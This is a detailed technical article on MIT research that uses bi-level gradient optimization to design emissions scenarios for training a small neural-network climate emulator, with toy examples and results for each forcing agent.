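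FaIR's equations are smooth, but automatic differentiation also requires software that tracks the model's operations. The team therefore wrote its own version of FaIR in JAX, a Python library that does this. They disclose using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to generate and optimize code for the study.

Doing the same for an ESM would be a huge job. Many ESMs contain millions of lines of Fortran, and Womack considers deriving their gradients by hand generally intractable. Davenport, Madan and colleagues (2026), in *JCM v1.1*, also name missing gradients and complex old code as obstacles in traditional models. Their model, also written in JAX, is differentiable, but it covers only the atmosphere. For now, an SCM is the practical choice for the search, even if someone later runs the finished scenario through a larger model.

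### Calibrating the SCM

The team chose the equations' parameters, such as the decay times and the sensitivity of each box, so that the SCM reproduces FaIR's temperatures. For the reference temperatures, they ran FaIR with the median value of each parameter from an ensemble by Smith and colleagues (2024), who had constrained the ensemble to match CMIP6 models or ranges assessed by the IPCC.

Womack calibrated the SCM one forcing agent at a time. If all agents had varied together, errors in their separate effects could have cancelled out, as in the coal plant example. The reference runs therefore include experiments that vary a single agent. The DECK already has an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide and a rise of 1 percent per year. For agents without such experiments, Womack created equivalents, such as an abrupt quadrupling of methane.

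The simple climate model is trained on the kind of single-agent runs that the emulator has to do without. This is legitimate because such runs require a lot of computation only in an Earth system model.

Within each agent, Womack also fitted the components in stages, for instance the carbon cycle separately from the thermal response. In each stage, the program keeps all other parameters fixed by setting their gradients to zero. It uses normalized root-mean-square error (NRMSE) to measure the mismatch with the reference runs, because warming in those runs ranges from less than 2°C to about 6°C.

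The fitting itself uses Adam, a common form of gradient descent. Plain gradient descent moves every parameter against its gradient by the same multiple, which works badly if the parameters have very different scales. An uptake fraction might be 0.2 and a decay time 394 years. Adam gives each parameter its own step size:

$$
\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}
$$

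Here $\theta$ is the parameter, $\eta$ is the overall step size, $\hat m$ is a running average of recent gradients, and $\hat v$ is a running average of their squares. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Consistently large gradients don't produce correspondingly large steps, because they also make the denominator large.

The result is one set of parameters, whereas FaIR's usual calibration produces many sets that together represent the uncertainty in the climate response. The algorithm therefore designs its scenario for one particular climate. That scenario may be less informative about a model that warms more strongly or more slowly, so the team recalibrated the SCM before applying the method to MESM.

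### The emulator's inputs

To predict the temperature in a given year, the emulator needs some memory of earlier emissions. It could take in its own prediction for the previous year, but then errors could build up from year to year. Womack instead summarizes the emissions history in five numbers for each forcing agent:

- emissions in the previous year
- total emissions so far
- three moving averages of emissions, with decay timescales of 5, 30 and 100 years

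The moving averages are exponential, meaning that recent years count most and the weight of older years fades gradually. Womack gives only the timescales, but the standard formula for a timescale of $\tau$ years is

$$
m_t = e^{-1/\tau}\,m_{t-1} + \left(1 - e^{-1/\tau}\right)E_{t-1}
$$

where $m_t$ is the average that the emulator receives for year $t$ and $E_{t-1}$ is the previous year's emissions.

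Suppose carbon dioxide emissions have been steady at 40 Gt per year for so long that all three averages equal 40, and then stop completely. From then on each average shrinks by the factor $e^{-t/\tau}$:

| Years after the stop | 5-year average | 30-year average | 100-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 28.7 | 36.2 |
| 50 | 0.002 | 7.6 | 24.3 |
| 100 | 0.00000008 | 1.4 | 14.7 |

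Both 10 and 100 years after emissions stop, the emulator receives the same value for last year's emissions, zero, and the same total. Without the averages, it would have to predict the same temperature in both years. The averages let it distinguish a recent stop from an old one and predict how the climate continues to adjust.

Womack chose the timescales to approximate those of the carbon cycle and the thermal response. The longest, 100 years, is short compared with the centuries the deep ocean takes to respond. About 400 years after carbon dioxide emissions stop, even the 100-year average has fallen below 1, so the inputs, and therefore the prediction, hardly change after that. Womack and colleagues suggest adding longer timescales to improve predictions of temperature long after emissions end.

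If emissions have always grown at the same exponential rate, the five inputs are redundant. They differ only by constant factors, which disappear when the emulator rescales the inputs, so it receives the same number five times. Adding more averages would not help.

### A network with sixteen neurons

With all five agents active, the emulator has 25 inputs on very different scales. Total carbon dioxide emissions can reach thousands of gigatonnes, while annual black carbon emissions are a few million tonnes. The program therefore standardizes each input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It takes both values from the training scenario and reuses them for the test scenarios.

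The emulator is a multi-layer perceptron, the simplest type of neural network. It has one hidden layer of sixteen neurons, and each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). A second weighted sum gives the temperature:

$$
\hat y_t = c + \sum_{j=1}^{16} w_j \tanh\!\left(b_j + \sum_{i} v_{ji}\,x_{t,i}\right)
$$

Here $x_{t,i}$ is standardized input $i$ for year $t$, and $v_{ji}$, $b_j$, $w_j$ and $c$ are the weights that training adjusts. The emulator has 433 weights with 25 inputs and 113 with carbon dioxide alone, compared with 108 million in ClimaX.

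The tanh function is nearly a straight line around zero and flattens towards −1 and 1. This shape lets the network represent curved relationships, such as the logarithmic forcing of carbon dioxide, but also limits extrapolation. If a neuron's weighted sum goes from 2 to 5, its output rises only from 0.96 to 0.9999. An emulator trained on a narrow range of emissions can therefore predict too little change for a scenario far outside that range.

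Tanh also suits the method because it is smooth and so has second derivatives everywhere. The method needs them because it differentiates through the training, and each training step already uses the derivative of the error with respect to the weights.

Training minimizes the mean squared error between the emulator's temperatures and the SCM's, without the normalization in NRMSE. Errors in the hottest scenario can therefore dominate when the baseline emulator trains on six scenarios at once. Training the baseline on a normalized error might make it somewhat better on the mild scenarios, which would narrow the gap to the optimized emulator.

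Both emulators train for the same number of steps, however many scenarios they learn from. In the thesis, they also share hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. For the paper, the team tuned these separately for each emulator, which makes the comparison fairer because settings that work well for one fluctuating scenario may work badly for six smooth ones.

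Womack kept the network small so that the search could train it repeatedly on a laptop, a MacBook Pro with an M1 chip. The other reason was to keep attention on the training data. Both emulators use the same simple network, so an improvement can't be attributed to its design.

Womack and colleagues argue that their results are a conservative estimate of the method's potential, because a more advanced network would probably predict better. Such a network could plausibly reduce the absolute error, but the method's advantage over the standard scenarios could also shrink. An emulator that already predicts well from poor training data, as DMD did when trained on High Emissions in the noise-free box model, has less room to improve with better data.

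## Optimizing the training scenario step by step

The MIT method nests one optimization inside another. The inner one is ordinary training: it adjusts the emulator's weights until the emulator fits the temperatures of the current training scenario. The outer one adjusts the training scenario until the trained emulator predicts a set of target scenarios well. The user picks the targets beforehand and computes their correct temperatures with the simple climate model (SCM). Mathematicians call this a bi-level optimization and write it as

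$$
U^{*} = \arg\min_{U}\; L_{\text{test}}\big(\theta_K(U),\,U\big)
$$

Here $U$ holds the training emissions, with one number for each forcing agent in each year. $\theta_K(U)$ is the emulator's weights after $K$ training steps on that scenario, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the emulator's error on the targets. $U$ appears a second time because the program scales the target inputs with statistics from the training emissions.

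The search changes the emissions, while Womack and colleagues fix the number of scenarios and their length in advance. Nearly all their experiments use only one scenario. A modelling centre with time for three runs could in principle optimize three scenarios together, but so far the team has only pooled two that it optimized separately.

### One round of the search

This pseudocode is shortened from the version in Womack's thesis. The emulator is `f`, its weights are `θ`, and MSE is the mean squared error.

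```
U = initial guess for the emissions
repeat until the error is low enough:
    y = SCM(U)                      # temperatures to learn from
    X = inputs(U)                   # five per forcing agent and year
    m, s = mean and standard deviation of X
    θ = θ0                          # back to the starting weights
    repeat K times:
        θ = θ - a * gradient of MSE( f((X - m)/s; θ), y )
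    L = error of f((X_target - m)/s; θ) on the target scenarios
    G = gradient of L with respect to U
    U = U - η * G
```

Each round discards the previous emulator and trains a new one from the same starting weights. If training continued from the old weights, the emulator would keep what it had learned from earlier versions of the scenario, and a low error would not show that the current version is informative by itself. Because every round uses the same starting weights, the finished scenario might suit them particularly well. An emulator builder can check this by retraining from several random starts.

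The error on the targets is an average of the NRMSE, the normalized error defined earlier, with a weight $w_i$ for the length of each target scenario:

$$
L_{\text{test}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathrm{NRMSE}_i
$$

Without the weights, a year in a short scenario would count for more than a year in a long one. For example, if one target lasts 100 years and has an NRMSE of 0.10, and another lasts 400 years and has an NRMSE of 0.05, the plain average is 0.075. If each weight is the scenario's length divided by the mean length, the weights are 0.4 and 1.6, and the average falls to 0.06. Scenarios that run to 2500 therefore influence the search more than those that end in 2100.

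Zewe writes that the search runs until the error reaches a certain threshold. Womack ran 1,000 rounds with carbon dioxide alone and several thousand with all five agents.

### A case small enough to work by hand

Replace the climate with a single formula, $y = u - 0.1u^2$, where $u$ is emissions and $y$ is warming. Each extra unit of emissions warms this climate a little less than the one before. The emulator is a straight line through zero, $y = \theta x$, with a single weight $\theta$. It trains on one point, which it can fit exactly:

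$$
\theta = \frac{y}{u} = 1 - 0.1u
$$

The targets are $x = 1$, where the correct warming is 0.9, and $x = 3$, where it is 2.1. Let the error be the sum of the two squared misses:

$$
L = (\theta - 0.9)^2 + (3\theta - 2.1)^2
$$

The optimization starts at $u = 5$. Training gives $\theta = 0.5$, so the emulator predicts 0.5 and 1.5. These predictions miss by 0.4 and 0.6, so the total squared error is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52.

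Multiplying two derivatives shows which way to move $u$. The error changes with the weight at a rate of $20\theta - 14.4$, which is −4.4 here. The weight changes with the training point at a rate of −0.1. The product is 0.44, so increasing $u$ would increase the error, and $u$ has to go down. With a step size of 2, it falls by 0.88 to 4.12, and the error drops to 0.21.

| Round | Training point u | Weight θ | Prediction at x = 1 (correct: 0.9) | Prediction at x = 3 (correct: 2.1) | Error |
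|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.00 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.520 |
| 1 | 4.12 | 0.588 | 0.59 | 1.76 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 3.59 | 0.641 | 0.64 | 1.92 | 0.099 |
| 5 | 2.97 | 0.703 | 0.70 | 2.11 | 0.039 |
| Limit | 2.80 | 0.720 | 0.72 | 2.16 | 0.036 |

The best training point is 2.8, between the targets of 1 and 3. Training at 1 would make the line too steep for 3, and training at 3 would make it too shallow for 1. The best point is closer to 3 because an error in the slope causes three times as much error at 3 as at 1. The remaining error of 0.036 comes from the emulator's design, since no straight line through zero fits both targets.

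Training the emulator on both targets by least squares also gives $\theta = 0.72$. One designed point does as well as the two targets together, but it can't do better, because 0.72 is already the best possible weight.

In the MIT study, the optimized emulator often outperforms the baseline emulator on the six scenarios the baseline was trained on. The baseline's error on those scenarios is therefore not a lower bound for the network, although Womack calls it the baseline's theoretical lower bound. If training always found the weights with the lowest possible score, training on other data could never beat training on the target scenarios themselves. The baseline's training must have failed to find the best weights, since it can't have lacked information about scenarios it was trained on. One possible reason is that training minimizes plain squared error, while the score uses normalized error.

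Both emulators also get a fixed number of training steps, and correlated inputs slow gradient descent. For a linear emulator whose two inputs have a correlation of 0.99, the difference between the inputs takes about 200 times as many steps to learn as their sum. A designed scenario could therefore help simply by making the network easier to train. This would be a real advantage, but training the baseline for longer would remove some of it.

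### Tracing the error back to the emissions

The real search works like the toy case, with thousands of emissions values instead of one and hundreds of weights. A change in the training emissions reaches the target error by two routes, so the gradient has two terms:

$$
\frac{dL_{\text{test}}}{dU} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{test}}}{\partial \theta_K}\,\frac{d\theta_K}{dU} \;+\; \frac{\partial L_{\text{test}}}{\partial X_{\text{test}}}\,\frac{dX_{\text{test}}}{dU}
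$$

The term with $\theta_K$ measures how the training emissions affect the error through the trained weights. It multiplies the error's sensitivity to each weight by that weight's sensitivity to the emissions.

The term with $X_{\text{test}}$ accounts for the scaling of the inputs. Suppose carbon dioxide emissions in the training scenario average 20 Gt a year with a standard deviation of 10. A target year with 40 Gt then enters the network as 2.0. If the search doubles the standard deviation and leaves the average unchanged, the same year enters as 1.0, so the prediction changes even if every weight stays the same.

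The weights depend on the emissions in two ways as well:

$$
\frac{d\theta_K}{dU} = \frac{\partial \theta_K}{\partial X_{\text{train}}}\,\frac{dX_{\text{train}}}{dU} \;+\; \frac{\partial \theta_K}{\partial y_{\text{train}}}\,\frac{dy_{\text{train}}}{dU}
$$

Changing the emissions changes both the emulator's training inputs $X_{\text{train}}$, such as the moving averages, and the temperatures $y_{\text{train}}$ that the emulator learns to reproduce. The derivative $dy_{\text{train}}/dU$ is calculated by differentiating through the SCM's physics.

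In the toy case these two parts are easy to separate, because $\theta$ is just $y$ divided by $u$. At $u = 4.12$, raising the input with the temperature held fixed would lower $\theta$ by 0.143 per unit of input. But higher emissions also cause warming, which raises $\theta$ by 0.043 per unit, so the net rate is the −0.1 from before. A search that left out this warming would overestimate the effect of each change by 43 percent at this point.

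A neural network has no formula like $\theta = y/u$, so the program has to differentiate every training step. For plain gradient descent with step size $a$, the sensitivity of the weights develops as

$$
\frac{d\theta_{k+1}}{dU} = \left(I - aH_k\right)\frac{d\theta_k}{dU} - a\,\frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{train}}}{\partial\theta\,\partial U}
$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_k$ contains the second derivatives of the training error with respect to the weights. Each training step thus multiplies the old sensitivity by a factor and adds the direct effect of the emissions on that step. The repeated multiplication can cause trouble. A factor of 1.05 grows to about 17,000 over 200 steps, while 0.95 shrinks to 0.00004. Machine-learning researchers call these exploding and vanishing gradients, and both are suspects in the failed runs below.

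With the gradient in hand, the update is the same as in the toy case:

$$
U_{n+1} = U_n - \eta\,\nabla_U L_{\text{test}}
$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is the step size. The team also uses momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. If that fraction is 0.9, a gradient that keeps pointing the same way eventually moves the emissions ten times as far per round as it would without momentum, while gradients that alternate in sign mostly cancel.

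### From constant emissions to the High scenario

Womack and colleagues illustrate the search with carbon dioxide as the only agent and a single target, H-ext, which is the High scenario extended to 2500. The initial guess is a constant 50 Gt of carbon dioxide per year.

An emulator trained on this guess predicts H-ext badly. One of its inputs, the previous year's emissions, is 50 Gt in every year. The moving averages climb towards 50 Gt and then stay there, so only the cumulative total keeps changing. The emulator therefore gets almost no data on what happens when emissions rise or fall, and they do both in H-ext.

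After the search has reshaped the curve for 1,000 rounds, an emulator trained on it predicts the temperatures of H-ext almost perfectly. The new curve shares some features with H-ext, such as switching between rising and falling and changing the direction of its bend, but it is clearly a different scenario. Womack and colleagues take this as a sign that the search has isolated the physically important features instead of memorizing H-ext.

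The example alone is too weak to support that reading. It shows that the gradient works and that 1,000 rounds are enough to make a bad scenario good for one purpose. But the search targeted H-ext's temperatures, and a network with 113 weights can match one smooth curve without getting the physics right. Better evidence has to come from scenarios not used in the search.

### How too few targets lead to overfitting

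In the toy case, optimizing for a single target can leave errors elsewhere. If $x = 3$ is the only target, the search moves the training point to 3 and the error there falls to zero. The emulator then predicts 0.7 at $x = 1$, where the correct value is 0.9, but the search doesn't penalize this error.

The same thing happened when the team used only the DECK experiments as targets. With carbon dioxide alone, this set has two scenarios, the abrupt quadrupling and the rise of 1 percent per year. The emulator's error on these two fell by 41 percent compared with the baseline, but its error on the six Priority 1 scenarios roughly tripled.

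The abrupt quadrupling is an especially odd target for a model that takes emissions as input. Quadrupling the concentration at once requires an enormous pulse of emissions, followed by a decline. The planet warms by 4°C in about 50 years, compared with about 200 years in the other high-warming scenarios. There is little reason for a training scenario that prepares an emulator for this shock to include the gradual changes of a policy scenario.

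A small set can sometimes work. Another set contains just two policy scenarios from MIT's *2025 Global Change Outlook*, both similar to the standard policy scenarios. With carbon dioxide alone, a search aimed at those two also reduced the error on most other sets. For methane, nitrous oxide and sulfur, however, Womack reports that the same two targets led to overfitting.

Adding targets can even improve the results on the original ones. With all five agents active, the search aimed only at the DECK reduced the error on the DECK by 36.6 percent, while the search aimed at all scenario sets together reduced it by 52.0 percent. A perfect DECK-only search would have done at least as well, because the scenario found by the other search was also available to it. The DECK-only search must have stopped early or got stuck in a poor solution, and the additional targets apparently helped the other search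 get past that point.

But using every scenario as a target leaves none for an independent test, so the team later turned to a second climate model.

### Step sizes and the methane failure

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the emissions move in each round. In the toy case, each round multiplies the distance from the best point by $1 - 0.2\eta$. With $\eta = 2$, the distance shrinks to 60 percent of its previous value each round. With $\eta = 5$, the search reaches the best point in one round. With $\eta = 10$, it alternates between 5 and 0.6 forever, with an error of 0.52 at both points. With any larger $\eta$, the jumps grow.

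Womack sets a separate learning rate for each of the five forcing agents because their gradients can differ by several orders of magnitude, and a step that suits one agent may be far too large or too small for another. He keeps each rate constant during the search and attributes the fluctuations in the five-agent run to this, where the error hardly changed at first and then fell unevenly. He suggests reducing the rates over time, a common remedy.

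The search that used methane as the only agent and targeted the Priority 2 scenarios did not converge. These scenarios are the second tier of the standard set, and most run to the year 2500. The resulting emulator was worse than the baseline on every set of scenarios, with 23 percent higher error on Priority 2.

Womack's two explanations are that the baseline emulator was already good at these methane scenarios and that the search was extremely sensitive to its settings. Methane stays in the air longer when there is more of it, so a small change in early emissions also alters the effect of later ones. Over several centuries these changes add up, and the search jumps back and forth between solutions, much as it did in the toy case when the step was too large.

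The sensitivity is the more convincing of the two. When he added the other scenario sets as targets, the error on the same Priority 2 scenarios fell to 42 percent below the baseline's, so the narrower search had missed a large possible improvement.

Sulfur is a different case. The sulfur-only search aimed at Priority 1 ended with an error 56 percent above the baseline's, but the error was still falling steadily after 1,000 rounds. The baseline's error was also so small that even a perfect scenario could have improved on it only slightly.

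### Where the search starts

The search only moves downhill from its starting point, so the initial guess matters. Womack compared three guesses for carbon dioxide: constant emissions, a bell-shaped (Gaussian) rise and fall, and a sine wave with a period of 175 years. The targets were the ScenarioMIP, DECK and *Global Change Outlook* scenarios.

After 1,000 rounds, all three starting guesses led to a better emulator than the baseline. The constant guess improved fastest. The sine wave started slowly but had nearly caught up by the end. The bell curve was about as good as the baseline before any optimization, but then improved more slowly than the others, probably because a better start leaves smaller gradients.

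The finished scenarios look quite different from each other. The constant and bell-shaped guesses both developed many rapid changes in curvature. The sine wave kept its regular timing, and the search mainly changed the height of each peak, so that no two waves were alike.

A sine wave is useful from the beginning because it makes the emulator's 5-, 30- and 100-year moving averages clearly different from one another. Under constant emissions, all three settle at the same value. In a calculation using a sine wave with a period of 175 years, the 5-year average keeps 98 percent of the swing and lags by about 5 years, the 30-year average keeps 68 percent and lags by 23 years, and the 100-year average keeps 27 percent and lags by 36 years. The emulator can therefore learn which average the temperature follows.

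This suggests choosing the wave's period to match the climate being emulated. Womack and colleagues propose first using a standard experiment, such as an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide, to find the climate model's main response times. Sine waves with matching frequencies would then serve as initial guesses, and the search would add whatever is still missing.

### Network size, moving averages and smoothness

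Womack also changed the emulator, with carbon dioxide as the only agent. The default emulator has one layer of 16 neurons and moving averages of 5, 30 and 100 years.

| Change from the default | Starting from constant emissions | Starting from a sine wave |
|---|---|---|
| 8 neurons | Failed to converge | Converged |
| Two layers of 16 neurons | Failed to converge | Converged after a brief spell of wild swings |
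| Averages of 1, 5 and 10 years | Fastest of the three sets of averages, and the most accurate | Converged |
| Averages of 30, 50 and 70 years | Slow start, then better than the baseline | Converged |
| Averages of 50, 100 and 200 years | Slowest, and never better than the baseline | Converged |

The runs with other network sizes that started from constant emissions went badly wrong. Womack's plots of these scenarios use an axis from −500 to 500 Gt of carbon dioxide per year, ten times the range for the sine wave. The upper limit is about twelve times the world's current emissions.

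Despite these failures, the method may still work with 8 neurons or two layers. Womack had tuned the learning rate and momentum for the default network and kept them for all the others. A different network has different gradients, so the old settings may have been wrong for it. Anyone who wants to use another emulator will probably need to tune the search again, which takes little compute as long as it runs on an SCM.

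When the search began from a sine wave, the finished scenarios were similar for all four network sizes, including one with 32 neurons. Womack and colleagues conclude that the search finds features of the physics, not quirks of a particular network. But the search barely changed the wave's period in any of these runs, so part of the similarity came from the starting guess. When the search began from constant emissions, the scenarios differed a lot between networks. The argument would be stronger if different starting guesses had led to similar scenarios.

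The baseline did best with moving averages of 30, 50 and 70 years, while the emulator optimized from constant emissions did best with averages of 1, 5 and 10 years. Giving both emulators the same inputs can therefore favor one of them. Choosing the best inputs for each would be a sensible remedy, but it would make it harder to attribute an improvement to the training data alone.

The finished scenarios are also much less smooth than the standard ones. The error formula has no term linking one year's emissions to the next, so the search can produce a jagged curve.

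Some jaggedness seems useful. Womack told Zewe that these "high-frequency wiggles and oscillations" help the emulator extract more information. They probably help by making the emulator's inputs change by different amounts. If carbon dioxide emissions are 10 Gt higher for a single year, the input for last year's emissions rises by 10, but the 5-year average rises by only 1.8 and the 100-year average by 0.1. The temperature hardly moves. The emulator can learn from such spikes that a single year of carbon dioxide emissions matters little and the total matters a lot, which is harder to learn from a scenario of steady growth, where the two rise together.

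This may not carry over to a full Earth system model. At the earlier estimate of about 0.0007°C per Gt, a one-year spike of 10 Gt warms the planet by 0.007°C. That signal is detectable in the SCM's output, which has no noise, but the noise in the box-model tests was 17 times larger and would hide it. For a noisy model, larger and slower swings are probably more useful than small, fast ones.

### Why many scenarios work equally well

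Three initial guesses led to three different scenarios, all better than the standard six. Repeated searches from the same guess also gave slightly different results because of random variation. Womack concludes that there are probably, for practical purposes, infinitely many good scenarios.

This is expected because a 600-year scenario for carbon dioxide has 600 values that the search can change. Those values affect the target error only through 123 numbers, which are the emulator's 113 weights and the mean and standard deviation of each of its five inputs. To a first approximation, there are therefore at least 477 independent ways to make a tiny change to the scenario without changing the error.

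The toy case has a single best training point only because the emulator trains on one point. With two training points, infinitely many pairs give the best weight of 0.72, including 1 and 3, 2 and 3.13, and 2.8 used twice.

"Optimal" in the paper's title therefore means locally optimal, in that the search found no small change that would improve the scenario. Better scenarios can still exist, as the DECK and methane cases show. Since many scenarios are equally good, a modelling centre could choose one that its model can run without crashing or that also interests other researchers.

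### Optimal experimental design and dataset distillation

Womack and colleagues place their method in optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing which measurements to make. A standard example is fitting a straight line to four noisy measurements, which can be taken anywhere between 0 and 10. Placing two at each end reduces the variance of the estimated slope by 44 percent compared with spacing them evenly. An emissions scenario is a measurement in the same sense, since it determines which parts of the climate model's behaviour appear in the data.

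The straight line also illustrates the main risk. If the true relation is curved, measurements at the two ends can't reveal it. The best design depends on assumptions about the system, and for a nonlinear system it depends on the parameters the experiment is supposed to determine. The MIT team handles this by assuming that the climate behaves like its SCM with one fixed set of parameters. Bayesian experimental design would instead average over many plausible sets, which would take more computing but make the scenario depend less on a single guess about the climate.

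Most classical design criteria, like the condition number in the earlier linear example, are meant to make parameter estimates precise. Others are meant to make predictions precise over a chosen range, and these are the most similar to the MIT method. But they usually minimize the expected variance due to noise, while the MIT search minimizes the emulator's actual error in a simulation without noise.

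The algorithm looks more like dataset distillation, a machine-learning technique that compresses a large dataset, say thousands of labelled photographs, into a few synthetic examples that train a network almost as well. Some versions use the same nested loop. They train a network on the synthetic examples, test it on the original data, and differentiate back through the training to improve the examples.

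Womack and colleagues consider their method fundamentally different from distillation because it generates new data for a specific target, while distillation extracts the important features of an existing dataset. But their targets are also a dataset that someone has to compute first, so the difference is less sharp than they suggest.

A more important difference is that the training temperatures always come from the SCM. A distilled image only has to be useful for training and need not resemble anything real. If the MIT search could invent temperatures as freely as emissions, it might find data that train the emulator even better, but those data would not describe a possible climate. The search produces an emissions curve, which anyone can use to repeat the experiment on a different climate model.

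## Testing the emulator on other scenarios

In most of the team's tests, the simple climate model (SCM) stands in for the real climate. The team runs a test scenario through the SCM, has the emulator predict temperatures from the same emissions, and compares the two curves. Because the same SCM also guided the search and supplied the training temperatures, the tests can show whether an emulator works on unfamiliar emissions, but not whether a scenario designed on one climate model works for another.

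### Which tests are independent

Information leakage means testing an emulator on scenarios that already influenced its training or optimization, which makes it look better than it would be on new scenarios. The table shows how the team used each set.

| Set | Scenarios | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Priority 1 | The six standard pathways | Target; also trains the baseline |
| Priority 2 | Extensions of five of those pathways, one with radical cuts after 2100 | Target |
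| DECK | Abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide; rise of 1 percent per year | Target |
| *Global Change Outlook* | Current Trends; Accelerated Actions | Target |
| DAMIP (detection and attribution) | Medium scenario with only greenhouse gases changing, or only aerosols | Target if all agents are active |
| GeoMIP (geoengineering) | High scenario with sulfur injection | Target if all agents are active |
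| AerChemMIP (aerosols and chemistry) | High-emissions pathway with deep cuts in short-lived pollutants | Held out |
| RAMIP (regional aerosols) | Greenhouse gases from one pathway, aerosols from another | Held out |
| RCPs and SSPs | Older plausible pathways from CMIP5 and CMIP6 | Held out |
| ZECMIP (zero emissions commitment) | Carbon dioxide emissions that rise, fall and then stop | Held out |

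The team ran one search for each target set and another for all of them together. Every target set helped shape the training scenario from the combined search, so an emulator trained on that scenario has to be tested on the held-out scenarios for the test to be independent.

An emulator optimized only for Priority 1 can be tested independently, for example on the DECK and the *Global Change Outlook*. Priority 2 is a borderline case. Womack and colleagues count it as free of leakage, but its scenarios continue Priority 1 scenarios past 2100, so the earlier decades are largely the same. This overlap shouldn't favor the optimized emulator over the baseline, which trained directly on those decades.

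Both emulators have an advantage on the six Priority 1 scenarios. The baseline trained on the correct temperature for every year of these scenarios, and emulators normally do best on the data they were fitted to. The optimized emulator never trains on them and benefits only indirectly, because the search adjusted its training scenario to reduce the error on them.

Beating the baseline on its own training data is therefore a hard test, even though the baseline's error there is not the lowest possible.

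### Fifty runs and one average

Repeated runs differ because of random variation, so the team made 50 independent runs of each configuration and reported the median and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the runs. A gain of "43 to 53 percent" means that a quarter of the runs gained less than 43 percent and a quarter gained more than 53 percent.

Womack's thesis gives more results, but only a single value for each. In the thesis, a search for carbon dioxide aimed at the two *Global Change Outlook* scenarios reduced the error on Priority 2 by 34 percent, but in the later 50 runs the reduction ranged from 3 to 21 percent. Some of this difference may be due to settings the team changed in the meantime rather than to chance. The thesis figures below are useful for the overall pattern, but small differences between them mean little.

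The averages over all sets can also be misleading, because the scenarios with the largest errors count the most. The team averages the errors of all scenarios before comparing the result with the baseline. With nitrous oxide alone, the combined search in the thesis reduced the error by 26 to 32 percent on three sets and by 77 percent on the DECK. The average error fell by 62 percent, about twice the reduction on most sets.

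### Carbon dioxide alone

With carbon dioxide as the only agent, most searches produced a better emulator than the baseline. These are the ranges from the 50 runs, where a positive number means a lower error than the baseline's:

| Search aimed at | Tested on | Improvement | Information leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sets | Average of all sets | 43 to 53% | Yes |
| Priority 1 | Average of all sets | 37 to 46% | Only from Priority 1 |
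| Priority 1 | Priority 1 | 39 to 53% | Yes |
| All sets | Priority 1 | 34 to 48% | Yes |
| *Global Change Outlook* | Priority 2 | 3 to 21% | No |
| All sets | Abrupt quadrupling | −15 to +30% | Yes |

The average from the search aimed at Priority 1 is more convincing because most of the sets it covers were not used in the search. It is only a few points below the average from the combined search, and the two ranges overlap. In the thesis the order was reversed, with 44 percent for Priority 1 and 41 percent for all sets. Adding targets therefore makes little difference to the average when carbon dioxide is the only agent.

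But these gains are mostly in scenarios that resemble the targets. In the thesis, the emulator optimized for Priority 1 had 46 percent less error than the baseline on Priority 2 and 64 percent less on the *Global Change Outlook*, but only 1 percent less on the DECK. It had become better at policy scenarios in general, but not at sudden changes.

The improvement is modest in degrees but large enough to matter. In the thesis, the baseline's error on Priority 1 is around 0.1 for every agent except sulfur, which means a typical error of about 0.2°C in a scenario that warms by 2°C. An improvement of 45 percent would reduce that to 0.11°C. The Low and Very Low scenarios differ by only 0.2°C in 2100, so a reduction of this size could make an emulator accurate enough to distinguish them.

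### The conflict with the abrupt quadrupling

No search did well on everything. Searches aimed only at plausible pathways either didn't reduce the error on the DECK or increased it, and the search aimed only at the DECK did poorly on plausible pathways, as described earlier. The combined search was a compromise. Its range for the abrupt quadrupling lies mostly above zero, but at least a quarter of the runs were worse than the baseline, even though this experiment was one of the targets.

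Womack and colleagues call the experiment a statistical outlier among the targets because the features that help an emulator handle the experiment's pulse of emissions conflict with those that help it handle gradual change.

The scaling of the emulator's inputs probably contributes to the conflict. Raising carbon dioxide from 280 to 1,120 parts per million takes about 6,500 Gt, or some 160 years of current emissions. If emissions in the training scenario averaged 40 Gt a year with a standard deviation of 30 Gt, even a pulse spread over ten years would enter the network each year at about 20 standard deviations above the mean, far into the range where the output of a tanh neuron barely changes with its input.

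The search could avoid this by making the training emissions vary much more, with a standard deviation of, say, 200 Gt. But because a single training scenario has only one scale, the difference between emitting 40 Gt a year and emitting nothing, which is what most policy scenarios are about, would then shrink from 1.3 standard deviations to 0.2.

This error may not matter to someone who only wants to compare policy scenarios, since none of them contains such a pulse. But climate scientists use the abrupt quadrupling to measure how strongly and how quickly a model responds, so an emulator that gets it wrong may have learned response times that only work for gradual changes. Even if an emulator predicts the experiment poorly, the experiment can still be good training data. In the earlier box-model tests, several emulators learned well from a sudden jump in forcing.

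### Results for each agent

The team repeated these tests with each of the other agents alone. The table gives the thesis results, again as improvements over the baseline.

| Agent | Search for Priority 1, tested on Priority 1 | Search for all sets, tested on Priority 1 | Search for all sets, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 47% | 34% | 41% |
| Methane | 36% | 32% | 36% |
| Nitrous oxide | 48% | 31% | 62% |
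| Sulfur | −56% | −65% | 3% |
| Black carbon | 65% | 61% | 60% |

Sulfur is the exception. Its small average improvement comes from the sulfur versions of the DECK experiments, where the error fell by 41 percent. On the other three sets, the emulator from the combined search did worse than the baseline.

The thesis and the paper give different results for sulfur. In the thesis, Womack found lower error than the baseline's on Priority 1 for all agents except sulfur. In the paper, Womack and colleagues report lower error for all five. The thesis search was still improving when it stopped, so it had probably not finished. The paper's results are also based on 50 runs, so they deserve more weight.

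The thesis attributes the lack of improvement to the simplicity of sulfur's effect. In the SCM, the temperature response to sulfur is nearly proportional to emissions and almost immediate, so six standard scenarios are enough to learn it. The loss is also small in absolute terms. The baseline's error was about 0.01, so an error 56 percent higher would still be about 0.016, a difference of less than a hundredth of a degree for a cooling of 1°C.

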